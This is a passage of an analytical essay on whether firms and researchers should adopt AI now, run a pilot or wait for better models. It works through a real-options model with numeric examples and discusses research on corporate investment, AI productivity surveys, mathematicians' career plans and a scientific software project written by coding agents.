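The first two terms are today's earnings minus the cost of installation. The rest is what the system earns later. By then the firm has learned d from running it (d no longer stands for the doubling time), and the system has gained a share ρ of AI's improvement, where ρ is called the upgrade capture.

A firm that waits sees M before it decides, and installs the system only if the earnings exceed the cost. Waiting is worth

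W = δ × the average of max(A·k0·M − I, 0).

A pilot costs p and earns nothing at first, but it raises the firm's ability by ℓ before the same decision:

P = −p + δ × the average of max(A·(k0 + ℓ)·M − I, 0).

Suppose that A, k0, m0 and δ all equal 1, and that installation costs 1.5. AI is equally likely to stay at 1 or to reach 3. The firm learns 0.1 from deployment and 0.3 from a pilot, which costs 0.1. If the firm waits and AI stays at 1, it doesn't install and gets nothing. If AI reaches 3, it gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so waiting is worth 0.75 on average. With a pilot, the firm gets 3.9 − 1.5 = 2.4 if AI reaches 3, which makes the average 1.2, or 1.10 after the pilot's cost. Deployment is worth 0.82 if upgrade capture is 20% and 1.59 if it is 90%. It is worth more than the pilot when upgrade capture exceeds about 45%.

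The table adds two other futures for the same firm.

| Choice | AI reaches 1 or 3 | AI certainly reaches 2 | AI reaches 2 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Pilot, then decide | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Deploy now, 20% upgrade capture | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Deploy now, 90% upgrade capture | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.58 |

The first two futures have the same average, but waiting and piloting are worth more in the uncertain one because the firm can decline to install if AI turns out poorly. In the last column, AI is better by 1 in every outcome. This raises the value of every choice, but deployment with low upgrade capture gains so little that waiting becomes worth more. To beat the pilot, deployment needs an upgrade capture of about 77%. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but can also make it less attractive to install today, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox.

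The pilot's advantage depends heavily on how much the firm learns from it. In this example, the firm has to learn at least 0.07 for the pilot to be better than waiting, so a polished demonstration from which it learns nothing wastes money. Tewari recommends using pilots to answer questions that will still matter after the model changes, such as whether the company may lawfully use its data, which cases need human judgment and how to measure quality. The company should also decide beforehand what result would lead it to deploy or give up.

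The example also assumes that a company learns three times as much from a pilot as from full deployment. Tewari accepts that it may learn more from deployment, because deployment exposes it to real working conditions. If the two learning figures are swapped, deployment with an upgrade capture of 20% is worth 1.06 and the pilot 0.80. So a company that expects to learn mainly from real use has a much weaker case for a pilot.

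The basic model does not include competition. Tewari suggests subtracting a firm's losses from entering the market late. In the first example, a loss of 0.3 reduces the pilot's value to 0.80, just below that of deployment with low upgrade capture. The model also treats AI progress as a single number, although AI improves much faster at some tasks than at others, and it assumes that building a system for easy upgrades costs nothing extra.

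### Have companies waited?

Some companies do seem to have held back. Tewari cites *Awaiting the Prompt?*, a 2026 working paper by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, which found that firms whose workforces are more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The paper attributes this to the option to wait while the effects of AI were so uncertain.

*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with that study, supports part of this explanation. It covers US corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, more exposed firms paid a larger premium over government interest rates, by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Share options and analysts' forecasts also pointed to more uncertainty about these firms. The increase in the premium is small,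 but more expensive credit can also reduce investment, so lower investment alone doesn't prove that managers chose to wait.

Many companies that adopted AI had gained little from it by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A typical firm that had waited until early 2026 to adopt AI would have lost little output, though it may have missed out on experience.

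### Does early experience last?

Mollick's learning trap is about that loss of experience, both in using AI and in doing the work itself. One kind of knowledge may last longer than the other.

Hedge funds offer some evidence that skill with AI matters. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that funds adopting generative AI earned 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year more than other funds, after adjusting for expected returns. They attributed the gain to the funds' AI talent and to ChatGPT's strength in analyzing information about individual companies. Smaller and younger funds that adopted AI saw no significant gain. So access to ChatGPT was not enough, but the comparison doesn't show that early practice with one model helped a fund use the next.

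Newer models have made some early AI skills much less valuable, such as the step-by-step prompt chains people learned to write in 2023. Knowing whether an answer is right should last longer. In a December 2024 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Mollick wrote that AI is often most useful to people who are already expert enough to spot its mistakes, and that it can harm learning when people use it to skip "necessary struggles".

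One recent project partly contradicts this. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes vaibify, a program of about 200,000 lines that helps scientists supervise coding agents. Barnes, an astronomer at the University of Washington, had agents write all of it, including an interface in JavaScript, a language Barnes does not know. Barnes never opened a source file, but the work took thousands of prompts, and more than 16,000 automatic tests check each change. Barnes still had to learn how to specify and test software.

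The learning trap therefore gives a company more reason to study its own problem early than to master the current model's quirks.

### Retesting with every release

Mollick advises keeping a list of tasks that AI can't yet do and trying them again whenever a new model comes out. A company that postpones a project will then notice when the reason for postponing it is gone.

Mollick has also proposed a test of how seriously a firm takes AI. OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Google's Gemini came out in the same week of December 2024. He asked whether firms had assigned people, including non-technical staff, to run such models through the firm's own benchmarks immediately, and whether they had changed any plans as a result. A firm's own tests are useful because general benchmarks can greatly overstate how well a model does ordinary office work. Unlike prompt templates, these tests also remain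 useful when the model changes.

Retesting helps only if the company can act on the results. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick reports that executives at companies that adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year earlier. According to the executives, these teams quickly complete projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months, but do so without much regard for the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, which has led to infighting.

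These figures are executives' impressions, and Mollick gives no measurements. They are compatible with the small average effects in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, because such teams are a tiny part of any company and the survey is older. Mollick blames the gap largely on AI products designed for one person at a time, which leave a company of 10,000 people with 10,000 private accounts.

A planner in such a company has to allow for a small team finishing the same project first. The legal review may still take as long as before, so it makes sense to begin it early even if the company waits to write the software.

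### When a paper takes longer than the technology

Academic projects are slow even after the research is done. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, Mollick says that the time from a new idea to a published paper is often longer than the time forecasters expected AGI to take. His extreme example is a paper he began in 2006 and published on 29 December 2016. But his comparison fits slow papers much better than typical ones. He had also published papers within a year or two, while forecasters then gave a "little over two years" even for weak AGI.

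The delay harms research about AI itself the most. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Mollick co-wrote, reports a field experiment in which consultants worked with GPT-4 in 2023. *Organization Science* published it in 2026, long after better models had replaced GPT-4. Such a study keeps more of its value if others can repeat it. In the Wharton contest over product ideas, the first results for GPT-4 were soon out of date, but researchers could still compare each new model's ideas with the students' ideas from 2021.

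Mathematicians have seen their field change even faster. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. When asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, 69.9% said less likely. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, so the results were partly out of date before the survey closed.

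The sample may also be skewed. The researchers, themselves at MIT, recruited people through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to answer. The question asked only about the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has decided to leave. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check".

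One case in the written answers resembles Kennedy's overtaken starship. A research group had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way, with little help from AI. After the group presented its unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, the student sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Other respondents were keeping to their plans. One intended to ignore the threat for now and be ready to change careers if necessary.

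Another respondent said their first paper came from tedious calculations that an older student had handed them. AI could now do these calculations easily, but the respondent learned a lot from the project and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. They want supervisors to keep giving students such projects. Comparing only finishing dates would rule out all such projects, since an AI would finish first.

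That also affects university hiring. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that papers alone should no longer be decisive evidence of ability, and that departments should rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. If departments do this, students will have less reason to rush a result into print before AI finds it, and more reason to take on a slower problem that teaches them a lot. Until then, choosing such a problem is a career risk.

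### Starting now for later agents to finish

Like Mollick, Barnes expects AI to be much better soon, but suggests this may be a reason to start a groundbreaking project now rather than wait. A problem that is out of reach today may become manageable in a few months, and better agents could then finish the project sooner. Barnes makes the suggestion in passing and doesn't test it, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for projects that can upgrade freely, where a team that starts immediately always finishes first.

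Barnes's own software is a modest example. Several generations of Anthropic's Claude models worked on it, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, along with an OpenAI model. The project could change models midway because its written design rules and tests let a new agent take over without breaking what already works. Barnes doesn't estimate how much time the newer models saved.

The time it takes to check code may limit the gain from better agents. Agents can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but Barnes reports that a person may need days or weeks to be convinced that the code is accurate and will last. If later agents only write faster, an ambitious project started now could leave its owner with more and more unchecked work. The plan works better if the researcher starts with the tests and a clear statement of what result would count as wrong.

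Some work also has to begin on a project's first day. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for how well scientists have documented AI's part in a result, and the fourth level requires a full record of prompts from the start of the project. Most of the early prompts for vaibify no longer exist, and a better model can't restore them.
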